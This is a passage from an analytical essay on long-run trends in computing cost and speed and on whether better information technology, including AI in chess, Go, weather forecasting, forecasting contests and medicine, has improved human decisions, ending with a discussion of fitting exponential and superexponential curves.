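Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, summarise a database they built for three functions: storing, transmitting and processing information. They tracked each function across different devices, so punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks and optical disks all belong to the same storage series.

| Measure | Period | Improvement per year |
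|---|---|---|
| Information stored per unit of volume | 1880–2004 | 20.8% |
| Information stored per dollar | 1920–2004 | 26.2% |
| Bandwidth (data sent per second) | 1850–2004 | 18.9% |
| Bandwidth per kilometre of cable per dollar | 1850–2004 | 19.1% |
| Calculations per second | 1890–2004 | 36.8% |
| Calculations per second per dollar | 1890–2004 | 30.9% |

These rates correspond to doubling times of roughly two years for calculations per second and nearly four years for bandwidth. A forecast for "information technology" therefore has to specify which function it covers. Using the same method, Koh and Magee found that batteries, power lines and engines improved by only 3 to 13% a year.

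*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) reanalyses the data and describes how Koh and Magee prepared them. Costs are in 2004 dollars, adjusted with the GDP deflator. Each series is a record series, which keeps only the best performance achieved up to each date. This is sensible when data on many machines are missing, because a researcher has to find only the best ones. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) adds that the records should come from the whole technology, because progress in one company's product often levels off while a rival's product continues the trend.

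A series of records can't show a reversal. If the price of storage doubles for three years, the series has no new points until someone beats the old record. It also leaves out the ordinary machines that most people use, and if a record holder is missing from the archives, progress appears to have happened later than it did. The speed series includes everything from mechanical calculators to supercomputers, so its record can rise because a government bought a bigger machine. Nordhaus estimated that an IBM supercomputer priced in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell personal computer of 2004.

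Magee (2008) used these data to explain Moore's success. In the workshop slides *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, Magee argued that Moore had unknowingly extended a trend in computing that was already about 50 years old. This seems to contradict Nordhaus's break in 1944. Magee pointed to a ten-million-fold improvement before Moore, but that total does not show when the improvement happened. In Nordhaus's data, the typical machine of the 1960s was about 160,000 times as fast as that of 1900–1939, and nearly all of the gain came after 1940. Nagy and colleagues' tests also rejected a constant growth rate for all six series. Magee is right that rapid progress began before Moore's chips, but the evidence that it had been equally rapid for 50 years is weak.

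Magee has a stronger argument against the view that Moore's law came true because chip makers planned around it. He pointed out that more than 40 technologies had improved roughly exponentially, at rates from about 1% to 45% a year, and that Moore's law was the only famous forecast for any of them. Technologies can therefore improve exponentially without such a forecast, though planning may well have kept the chip industry's progress steady.

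### Components, speed and cost

The name "Moore's law" has spread far beyond Moore's own two forecasts. Hutcheson (2006), in *Moore’s Law and the race to the bottom*, quotes Moore himself as saying that it had come to mean almost anything about semiconductors that looks like a straight line on logarithmic paper. Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, traces the main versions in roughly this sequence:

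| Version | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 1 year |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chip | 2 years by about 1980 |
| 1980s | Transistors on a chip | 18 months |
| Early 1990s | Power of a microprocessor | 18 months |
| Later 1990s | Computing power at a fixed cost | 18 months |

For a long time these versions were easy to confuse, because smaller transistors improved everything at once. Each transistor used less power as it shrank, so a chip of the same size could hold more of them without getting hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. Smaller transistors also switched faster, which let engineers raise the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second.

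Dennard scaling ended around 2004, and faster clocks began to produce more heat than a chip could get rid of. Manufacturers kept adding transistors but used them to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Extra cores help only when a program can divide its work. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, the program can never run more than ten times faster, however many cores it has. Since the mid-2000s, doubling the number of transistors on a chip has therefore not necessarily halved the time it takes to finish a task.

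Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in a long forecast. Over 20 years, computing per dollar that doubles every two years doubles ten times and grows about 1,000-fold. If it doubles every three years, it grows about 100-fold. The popular figure of 18 months gives about 10,000-fold growth, and Moore's original figure of one year gives about a millionfold. A forecaster who thinks some machine needs 1,000 times as much computing per dollar would expect it after 15 years at the 18-month rate and after 30 years at the three-year rate.

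### Tuomi against Kurzweil

Tuomi argued in 2002 that nobody needs to worry about the end of Moore's law, because it never accurately described the industry. In his view, people had changed its definition and chosen data that suited them.

One of Tuomi's examples is the 1975 calculation in which Moore attributed a factor of 100 to clever design. Moore was explaining an increase to about 64,000 components, but his latest data point was a 16,384-bit memory chip, which he plotted at roughly 32,000 components. According to Tuomi, the 64,000-component chip was fictitious. Intel introduced its first 64-kilobit memory chip in 1979, and the 1975 chip was on sale for only a few months.

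This objection weakens Moore's explanation more than his trend. Clever design would account for a factor of about 50 with 32,000 components, and about 26 with 16,384. The doubling time since 1959 would lengthen only from 12 months to at most 14. Tuomi's evidence about ordinary chips is more serious. In a chart Moore published in 1979, most of Intel's recent chips had between a tenth and a thousandth as many components as the "Moore's Law limit". The law described the most complex chip that was technically possible, which most customers did not buy.

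Tuomi also objected to the economics of Moore's 1965 argument, which treated design and factory costs as negligible and assumed that customers would buy whatever the industry could make. He thought this had been a good approximation under the industry's unusual early conditions but was becoming less accurate. The cost of chip factories supports his view. Nagy and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate that the cost of building one was doubling every three years.

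Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in 2003 by citing two computers he had used. One, at MIT in 1967, cost several million dollars and carried out a quarter of a million instructions per second. The other cost him $2,000 shortly before he wrote the reply and carried out a billion instructions per second. Kurzweil wrote that if Tuomi was right, these machines must never have existed. He accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress in information technology was linear.

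Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber concluded in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that Tuomi and Kurzweil were using the word "exponential" in different senses. Tuomi meant growth at a constant percentage rate, while Kurzweil used the word very loosely.

If the first of Kurzweil's two computers cost $4 million, computing per dollar rose about 8 million-fold in 36 years, even before adjusting for inflation, an average doubling time of about 19 months. Two computers cannot show that the rate was constant, because an exponential can be drawn through any two points, and Nordhaus's data show that it wasn't. In Kurzweil's own theory, the doubling time also shrinks, so he and Tuomi should have agreed that the growth was not exponential in the strict sense, which requires a constant doubling time. Tuomi's sense is the one that matters for a forecast with a date, since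 the date depends on the rate.

### Trends that slowed

Muehlhauser and Rieber also looked for information technologies that had stopped improving at their old rate. Clock speed grew exponentially for decades until 2004. Kurzweil's 2005 book charted clock speed up to 2016 using an industry projection from 2002, but actual speeds fell far short of that projection.

Growth in computer memory capacity slowed more gradually. For about 20 years, manufacturers introduced a chip with four times the capacity every three years, which is a doubling time of 18 months. After 1998 the capacity doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Capacity grew about 32-fold from 1998 to 2010, but would have grown 256-fold at the old rate. Growth in memory capacity per dollar slowed too. The price of SRAM, a faster kind of memory, fell sharply in the 1980s and more slowly after that.

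The price of hard disk storage had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed fairly flat. Some online storage and computing companies struggled because they had based their own prices on the expected fall. The floods explain the sudden rise but are a less convincing explanation for flat prices years later. In a series of record low prices, the rise would have appeared only as a gap between records.

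Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's series with newer processors and found that calculations per dollar were still growing exponentially. They warned that this might not last, because heat was making it harder to use all of a chip's transistors at once. A forecaster should check each component that an AI system needs, because cheap calculations are less useful if memory becomes the expensive part.

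### Processors and AI chips since 2000

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. For ordinary processors (CPUs), they combined launch prices with scores on standard sets of programs. They also studied graphics processors (GPUs), which manufacturers designed for video games. AI developers later adopted GPUs because they can do many calculations at once. Prices are in 2021 dollars, adjusted with the GDP deflator.

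Coyle and Hampton report that the cost of GPU computing fell by about 8% a year after 2015. This is a base-10 logarithmic rate, so it means that a dollar bought about 21% more computing each year. Nordhaus used natural logarithms, so his 64% a year after 1980 means about 90% more computing per dollar each year. The table converts Coyle and Hampton's results to doubling times. The last row combines the two kinds of chip, weighted by their shares of computing in the world's fastest supercomputers.

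| Chips | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs, average of four tests | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 21 years |
| GPUs (from 2006) | – | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |
| Supercomputer mix | 1.6 years | 3.0 years | 5.1 years |

The 21-year doubling time for CPUs is misleading because one of the four tests skews it. On that test, which measured how fast a machine finished a single scientific task, the cost of computing rose by about 15% a year after 2015. The other three tests together give a doubling time of nearly eight years, which is still a severe slowdown from the early 2000s. The slowdown began before the pandemic disrupted chip supplies.

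Whether GPUs continued the earlier trend in computing per dollar depends on which period they are compared with. Until 2015, they improved almost as fast as the computers in Nordhaus's data had from 1945 to 1980, when computing per dollar doubled about every 1.9 years. They never improved as fast as computers had from 1985 to 2006. After 2015, they improved more slowly than computers had in either period, and slightly more slowly than computers had from 1975 to 1985. The doubling time for 2015–2022 is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 6 years. The comparison is also rough because Nordhaus priced whole computers, while Coyle and Hampton priced chips.

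Prices also reflect competition and demand. The performance-adjusted price of Amazon's cloud computing in the United Kingdom fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI may have pushed up the price of chips that are good at scientific calculations. During a shortage, chips can improve while the amount of computing a dollar buys stays the same.

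Coyle and Hampton's data end in 2022, so they cannot show whether the AI chips of 2025 and 2026 returned to the older trend. A GPU from 2026 should provide about twice as much computing per inflation-adjusted dollar as one from 2022 if the trend since 2015 has continued, and nearly four times as much if the 2006–2015 trend has resumed. To match the rate of improvement in Nordhaus's data for 1995–2006, it would have to provide about 11 times as much. The comparison has to use the same number format for both chips, because AI chips can do more calculations per second when each number has fewer digits. A manufacturer that switches to shorter numbers can therefore advertise a large increase in speed even if the chip is no faster in the older format.

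## Whether better information technology led to better decisions

At the rates in Nordhaus's data, a dollar bought more than 100 billion times as much computing in 2006 as in 1950. Nobody has a comparable series for the quality of decisions. A forecaster who expects better machines to improve human judgement therefore has to rely on evidence from a few activities, such as board games, weather forecasting and trade, where people have made the same kind of decision for decades and kept records.

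### Why there is no general series

A good decision can turn out badly. A farmer who plants a crop that succeeds nine years in ten has not chosen foolishly if it fails one year. To judge the choice, a researcher needs many similar choices or a better estimate of the odds than the farmer had. The decisions people face also change over time. A doctor in 1850 had few treatments to choose from, most of them useless, while a doctor today has thousands, so their decisions cannot be measured on the same scale.

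Income, literacy and book counts go back centuries, but they don't measure the quality of decisions. A steam engine raises its owner's income even if the owner's decisions are no better than before. The cities with printing presses in Dittmar's study may have grown because they attracted migrants. Literacy rates measure how many people can read, not how they use the skill. In a book count, an arithmetic textbook for merchants counts the same as a manual for witch trials.

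Measuring whether information technology improved decisions requires decisions that stay comparable over time, a score for each one, and a way to separate the technology's effect from everything else that changed in the same years. Board games meet the first two requirements unusually well, because the rules stay fixed, players write down every move, and a program far stronger than any person can now score games from any period. The third is harder to meet. The best evidence comes from cases in which some people got the technology and others did not, for reasons unrelated to their talent.

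### Chess moves since 1890

*Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) has the longest series. It compares 1.6 million moves from more than 24,000 chess games, played by world champions and their opponents between 1890 and 2014, with the choices of a chess engine, a program that picks the best move it can find. According to Nautilus' *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition* (2020), the study left out opening and endgame moves that players know by heart.

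Players chose the move a chess engine rated best 44% of the time at the start of the record, 52% by the 1990s and 60% by 2010, according to Cosmos' *Technology helps make better chess players*. The first eight-point rise took about a century, while the second took less than twenty years and coincided with the arrival of strong chess programs on home computers.

The improvement in chess came with new generations of players, who played better at every age than those born earlier. A tool that helped everyone at once would have improved old and young players together. Computers may have produced this pattern by changing how children learned chess, but better coaching and more tournaments could also explain it. In LMU's *Better than our predecessors* (2020), Sunde said that the model cannot show whether the trend will continue.

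A second scoring exercise shows roughly how large the gain was. The AI researcher Jean-Marc Alliot analysed 26,000 games played by champions and calculated that Magnus Carlsen, the champion at the time, would have beaten Vasily Smyslov, a champion of the 1950s, by 57 to 43 (Friedel, 2017, *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*). That is a lead of about 50 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. The best engines drew level with the best humans only in the early 2000s, and they now lead Carlsen by about 700 points.

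The acceleration in the 1990s looks much smaller in a wider sample. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, scored 11.6 million decisions from 1985 to 2021 in games played by each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 seniors. Between 1995 and 2010, the top 20 improved their share of optimal moves by about 2%, whereas Strittmatter and colleagues had found more than 8%. The lower figure is probably the better guide to elite chess, because there are so few world champions that one exceptional player can shift their average. The juniors improved suddenly around 1999 and the seniors in the mid-2010s, though the seniors' jump may only reflect how few of their earlier games were available.

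Bilalić and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between the strength of the best available chess engine and the accuracy of the top players. This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because any two things that rose over the same 37 years will correlate. Top players' accuracy did not visibly improve with the neural-network engines of the late 2010s, and it fell in 2020 and 2021, possibly because players had less time per game and were playing from home during the pandemic.

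A forecaster would have trouble detecting better chess play from ratings, because ratings come from results against other rated players. If everyone improves together, nobody's rating has to change. Ben-Moshe and Genesove, in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, studied the much stronger chess engines that became freely available in autumn 2020. By the end of 2021, the share of drawn games had risen by about four percentage points, while the distribution of ratings had hardly changed. The extra draws could mean better play, or that both players had prepared the same safe openings.

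The Cold War offers a better way to isolate the computer's effect, because players in Western Europe could buy chess computers from 1977, while Soviet players could not get them until the late 1980s. Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka, whose summary appears in INSEAD Knowledge, compared more than 20,000 players across half a million tournament games. Western players improved faster once they had computers, and Soviet players partly caught up after 1989. The catch-up is weaker evidence of the computer's effect, because the fall of the Iron Curtain also let Soviet players travel and earn prize money abroad. The early machines helped only players weaker than the machine, which may explain why the best players started to improve so late.

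### Go before and after superhuman programs

The quality of play changed much more abruptly in Go, a game in which two players place stones on a board to surround territory, than in chess. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) scored 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, the Go program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo preferred. A smaller difference between the two estimates counted as a better decision.

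Decision quality among professional Go players stayed almost flat for 66 years. It rose quickly after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the public could first download programs of that strength in 2017. Over the flat decades, computing became more than 100 billion times cheaper and Go players got databases, email and online play, but none of this visibly improved professionals' opening moves. Professionals lacked a source of better moves, which cheaper computing did not provide until a program could outplay them.

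Go players improved faster than chess players had, partly because Go programs overtook people more suddenly. Before AlphaGo, the best Go program was rated almost 2,000 Elo points below the best human. AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, reached 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, while no human has passed 3,900. Chess engines overtook people gradually, so chess players never received so much new advice at once.

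*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 749,190 moves by 1,241 professional Go players from 2015 to 2019. Before AI Go programs came out, the average move reduced a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the best move. Afterwards this loss shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Players may not use programs during matches, so they must have learned to choose better moves unaided.

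One worry about these studies is that a player who copies a program will score well when a similar program evaluates the moves. Shin and colleagues therefore excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still improved. Memorised sequences cannot account for all of the improvement, because players also got better at moves 21 to 50, by which time nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before, and at replying to an opponent's inferior move.

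Their explanation for the improvement is less certain. They argue that programs encouraged players to try new moves, and they identified the first move in each game that made it different from every earlier game. The table shows move quality in percentage points, relative to ordinary moves before the programs.

| Kind of move | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Move that takes the game into new territory | −0.61 | +0.50 |
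| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

The departing moves improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60. But only one of the 60 scored moves in a game is a departing move, so its extra improvement adds less than 0.01 points to the average. Novelty may have helped indirectly, by leading to positions in which players thought harder, but one cannot tell from these numbers whether it did.

New moves can also make players more alike if everyone adopts the same ones. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied professional matches from 2003 to 2021 and concluded that AI had advanced players' knowledge but made it less diverse.

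South Korean conscription helps separate the effect of Go programs from other changes in the game. Men there must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months, during which they have little access to the programs. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used 1.3 million moves to compare professionals who were serving with those who were not. Players with access improved, while soldiers did not. This is stronger evidence than the trend alone, although soldiers also played fewer games and had fewer people to study with.

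In the same data, players barely improved after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. The gains began after October 2017, when a free program called Leela Zero let players see the moves it had evaluated, its rating of each one and its predicted continuations. The 2021 paper concludes that people learned from the program's reasoning rather than its moves. But Leela Zero also gave players an opponent that was always available and instant analysis of any position, so the timing alone cannot show that access to its reasoning caused the gains. Either way, the first clear sign that experts had learned from a superior method came nineteen months after AlphaGo demonstrated it.

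### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters have made the same kinds of predictions every day for decades, and they can soon check whether they were right. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reported that forecasts three to ten days ahead had been improving by about a day per decade, so a six-day forecast was about as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. The usual score compares predicted and actual departures from normal weather, so predicting that July will be as warm as usual doesn't improve it.

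Weather forecasts have steadily gained about a day of range per decade, but sustaining this has taken enormous growth in computing. The gain is small relative to that growth because small errors in the starting conditions grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, a forecaster has to halve the initial error to see two days further ahead. The progress is linear only because it is measured in days. Satellites and better methods for combining observations also contributed.

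AI models have recently improved hurricane forecasts faster than general weather forecasts improved in the past, when a gain of one day took a decade. AFP (2026), in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, reported that the US National Hurricane Center had used AI models since June 2025, and that Google DeepMind's model predicts three days ahead about as well as earlier models predicted two. The meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that up to 6 September 2026 the DeepMind model had predicted storm tracks better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and storm strength about equally well.

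A better forecast improves a decision only if somebody can act on it. An extra day's warning helps a city that needs two days to evacuate, but does little for people who have no car or who ignore the warning. Forecasts have been scored over time, but there is no comparable series for how well people respond to them.

### Cotton and sardines

Merchants and fishermen have to decide where to sell, and prices show how well they chose. If cotton sells for much more in Liverpool than in New York, even after transport costs, merchants have missed a chance to profit by shipping it there.

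Before the transatlantic telegraph opened on 28 July 1866, news crossed the ocean by steamship in about ten days. LSE Business Review's *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (2018) describes a rise in British demand for cotton that did not raise New York prices until a ship brought the news on 9 October. Merchants then exported an unusually large amount of cotton.

Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, used historical newspapers to compare prices, shipments and news in the cotton trade between New York and Liverpool before and after the transatlantic telegraph cable opened in 1866. Afterwards, the price difference between the two markets became smaller and steadier. Trade grew and also became more volatile. The volatility is a sign of better decisions here, because merchants were shipping more when demand was high and less when it was low. In a summary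 for VoxEU, she estimates the gain at about 8% of the annual value of the trade. The growth in trade is weaker evidence than the faster response to news, because the American Civil War had ended only the year before and cotton exports were recovering.

Merchants most wanted to know the price on the day their cotton arrived, and they still had to predict it after the telegraph was introduced. Suppose that mail and cotton both took 10 days to arrive. A merchant who relied on the mail was predicting a price 20 days after his latest news, while a merchant with the telegraph was predicting it 10 days after. If prices move randomly, the typical error grows with the square root of the time, so the telegraph would have reduced it by about 29%. The remaining error was due to the 10 days the cotton spent in transit.

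Mobile phones solved a similar problem in Kerala, in southern India, where fishermen used to land their sardines without knowing the price at other beaches. On 14 January 1997, eleven fishermen at one beach threw away their catch, although 27 buyers within 15 km would have taken it. Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, surveyed fishing markets between 1997 and 2001, while phone coverage spread along the coast. Coverage arrived at different times in different places, so he could compare places that had it with places that did not yet. Once phones arrived, prices on different beaches moved much closer together, and fishermen, who had been throwing away 5 to 8% of the catch, stopped wasting fish. The share of boats that sold outside their home market rose from almost none to about a third, according to the Oxford Internet Institute.

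Critics have since questioned Jensen's methods, and other field research has reached contrary conclusions about how fishermen use phones. Still, because phones arrived in different places at different times, the study is a stronger test than a simple before-and-after comparison. However, it concerns a perishable product with buyers a short boat trip away. A farmer who can sell to only one dealer would gain little from learning of a better price elsewhere.

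In both markets the gain was a one-time step. Once merchants could get prices within the day, faster cables could add little. A forecaster who extrapolated the improvement of 1866 into later decades would have overestimated later gains, as would one who extrapolated the jump in printed books after 1500.

### Witch-hunting manuals

Information technology can also spread bad decisions. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000. Belief in witches was already centuries old, so it alone cannot explain why the trials multiplied when they did.

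In *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024) attribute much of the spread of witch trials to print. Manuals such as the *Malleus Maleficarum*, first published in the 1480s, gave officials a theory of witchcraft and instructions for prosecuting it. The three sociologists compared the publication of these manuals with the timing of trials in 553 cities. Doten-Snitker told Cosmos that cities learned from the books and also from watching trials in neighbouring cities.

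The study cannot prove that the manuals caused the trials, because printers might have issued new editions where interest in witches was already growing. The worst persecutions also came about a century after the first manuals, during decades of religious war and failed harvests. Still, the evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that cheaper information reliably improves judgement. The press made a bad procedure easier to copy, just as it did a good method of bookkeeping.

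In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari uses the same witch-hunting manual to argue against what he calls the "naive view" of information, that more information leads to truth, and truth to wisdom and power. He argues that information mainly connects people, and that a shared falsehood can do this as well as a shared fact. In his view, finding the truth requires institutions that look for their own mistakes, such as scientific societies, and these are expensive to maintain. He contrasts the manual's popularity with the poor early sales of Copernicus's book on the motion of the planets.

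Sales are a poor measure of influence in that example. The astronomer Owen Gingerich located about 600 early copies of Copernicus's book and found notes in them by many of the leading astronomers of the following decades, so the people who could test the theory had read it. This objection is consistent with Harari's broader claim and even strengthens it, because what mattered was a community that checked the book against observations of the sky.

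### Why information helped in some cases

The obvious difference between these cases is feedback. A chess player knows the result within hours, a fisherman knows the price when the boat lands, and a forecaster knows the next day whether it rained. All three also agree with their rivals about what counts as success, and they bear the consequences of their own mistakes.

Witch trials also produced feedback, often quickly. Interrogators tortured suspects until they confessed and named others, and each confession seemed to confirm the witch-hunting manual. No result could have shown that the procedure was wrong. The speed of feedback therefore matters less than whether it is independent of what the decision-maker already believes, as rainfall is independent of the weather forecast.

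Good feedback is not enough on its own. Go professionals' opening moves barely improved for 66 years, even though the players had an undisputed standard of success throughout. They were comparing themselves with one another, so an error they all made put none of them at a disadvantage. Feedback also helps only people who use it well. *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, a study of online chess players, found that players did better after asking for an AI's analysis of games they had lost, and worse after asking about games they had won.

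The evidence for better decisions also comes from the activities in which people were most likely to learn, because researchers can score decisions only where a shared standard exists. The gains in Go and sardine fishing therefore give little reason to expect similar gains in war, marriage or constitutional reform, where nobody can score a century of decisions in the same way.

### AI forecasting contests

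Forecasting contests come closer to testing general judgement, since their questions cover politics, business and science. Their scores are weak evidence about long-run trends, because the questions change each season and some are much easier than others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise is unimpressive. A forecaster's score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of others who answered the same questions.

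The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. Its results posts from 2025 had titles such as "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that on questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but had been 20 points in spring 2025. The score is logarithmic, so a 20-point lead means that the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to what actually happened, while a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% more. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before.

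Another contest, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In October 2025 the superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. By July 2026 the organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, had concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the models had probably caught up.

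Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objects that some questions come from prediction markets and the contestants are given the market price. Of 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, 442 scored worse than that price and none reliably beat it. A contestant who copied the price would have done very well, so parity on these questions may be little evidence of anyone's judgement. The objection does not apply to the other questions, and the Metaculus results point the same way.

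These contests measure how quickly machines improved relative to a human benchmark. They contain no evidence that the people got better or worse.

### The machine, the person or the pair

One simple way to tell whether an improvement comes from a person's skill or from the tool is to take the tool away. Professional Go players still choose better moves than they used to when they play without programs, so part of the improvement is their own. Cotton merchants would have lost their improvement if the telegraph cable had broken, because it had given them better information but not better judgment. In hurricane forecasting, the gain comes mostly from the model. Official forecasters could consult DeepMind's model along with all the others, but their track forecasts were still less accurate than the model's.

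Experiments suggest that this last result is common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When the AI alone was better than the people alone, people tended to reduce accuracy by overruling it when it was right.

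Trials published in 2025 show real gains for people with AI help, though not always for the combination:

- Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors written cases. Doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it.
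- Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied almost 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI tool that warned of possible errors made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by other doctors. Patients did not report a significantly better recovery.
- Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, had 991 people forecast real events. Those with a language model as an assistant were 24 to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. An assistant that the researchers had instructed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates helped about as much as one instructed to forecast well.

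The last result is odd if people improved by taking good advice. Perhaps any conversation about the question made them think longer, or perhaps the model's knowledge of the facts outweighed its bad instructions. All three trials used models far weaker than those of late 2026. As models improve, a person has fewer chances to add something the model missed, so the pair's advantage over the model alone is likely to shrink even while its advantage over the unaided person grows.

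Relying on a tool can also weaken people's existing skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies without the AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall.

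The doctors used the AI while they worked, whereas the Go professionals studied with it between matches and then played without it. That may be why the doctors seem to have lost skill and the Go professionals seem to have gained it. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a 12-week field experiment that addresses this difference. More than 200 chess-club students received automatic tips from an AI, and some could also ask it for the solution at any time, so that the researchers could see when such help reduces the effort that builds skill.

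Studies have found different patterns in who learns most. Among Go professionals, Choi and colleagues found larger gains for weaker and younger players. Among the online chess players, the stronger ones gained more, because they asked for feedback more often and were far more likely than weaker players to ask after a loss. Motivation may explain the difference, since the Go professionals' livelihoods depended on studying the new programs, while the chess players could choose to look only at their wins.

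## Choosing a curve and stating the uncertainty

To forecast from the records of computing costs and speeds, a forecaster has to choose a formula and state how wrong the result could be.

### Testing the exponential on six series

Nagy and colleagues tested whether information technology had really improved exponentially, using Koh and Magee's six record series. Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series. This method assumes that the logarithm really does rise in a straight line, and that one point's distance from the line gives no clue to the next point's. Both assumptions failed when Nagy and colleagues examined the errors, so they used a more flexible formula for performance y in year t:

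y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

The constants α and β set the level and the pace, and the shape parameter λ sets how the curve bends. As λ approaches 0, the formula becomes the ordinary exponential, e^(α + βt). A positive λ makes growth slower than exponential, and a negative λ makes it hyperbolic. Because λ varies continuously, the test for exponential growth is whether the data rule out λ = 0.

In this formula the growth rate equals β × y^(−λ). Roodman's rule for world output is the same, except that it adds random shocks and writes −λ as B. Von Foerster's population equation also has this form. When λ is negative, the doubling time falls by 0.69 × |λ| years each year. A technology that now doubles every two years would reach infinity in 58 years if λ is −0.05, and in 96 years if λ is −0.03.

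Nagy and colleagues also allowed errors close together in time to be correlated. A record set soon after an unusually high one will probably be unusually high too, so two points a year apart carry less information than two points decades apart. In their model, this correlation fades exponentially with the time between points. Ignoring it would usually make a trend look more certain than it is.

In all six series, λ was below zero by a statistically significant amount, so none of them fit a plain exponential. But the dates at which the fitted curves reach infinity were far too uncertain to use.

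Rejecting the exponential left open which curve should replace it. Besides the hyperbolic curve, Nagy and colleagues tried two other superexponential curves: a piecewise exponential and Kurzweil's double exponential. The piecewise exponential has one constant growth rate before a break and another after it, with the year of the break fitted to the data. They compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion, which favors a close fit but penalizes each adjustable number. Compared with the hyperbolic curve, the piecewise exponential scored better in five of the six series and the double exponential scored worse in four, but the differences were too small to rank the three.

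The table shows how much the choice of curve matters. It assumes that all three curves have a doubling time of two years today. The doubling time stays constant in the piecewise curve, while in the other two it is currently shrinking at the rate that λ = −0.05 implies.

| Years from now | Piecewise exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32-fold | 44-fold | 45-fold |
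| 30 | 33,000-fold | 840,000-fold | 2.4 million-fold |
| 50 | 34 million-fold | 940 billion-fold | 3 × 10^17-fold |

After ten years, the double exponential and the hyperbolic curve differ by about 2%, which is too little to detect in any historical series of computing performance. After 50 years, they differ by a factor of more than 300,000.

Theory does not settle the choice either. Nagy and colleagues derived their formula from a model in which each new record occurs only after the last of many separate advances has been made, but λ can be positive, zero or negative in that model. They also fitted all their curves to the complete data, which left no later data for testing forecasts. They expected the piecewise curve to forecast badly despite its good score, because anyone who accepts one past break has no reason to rule out a future one.

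### A random walk with drift

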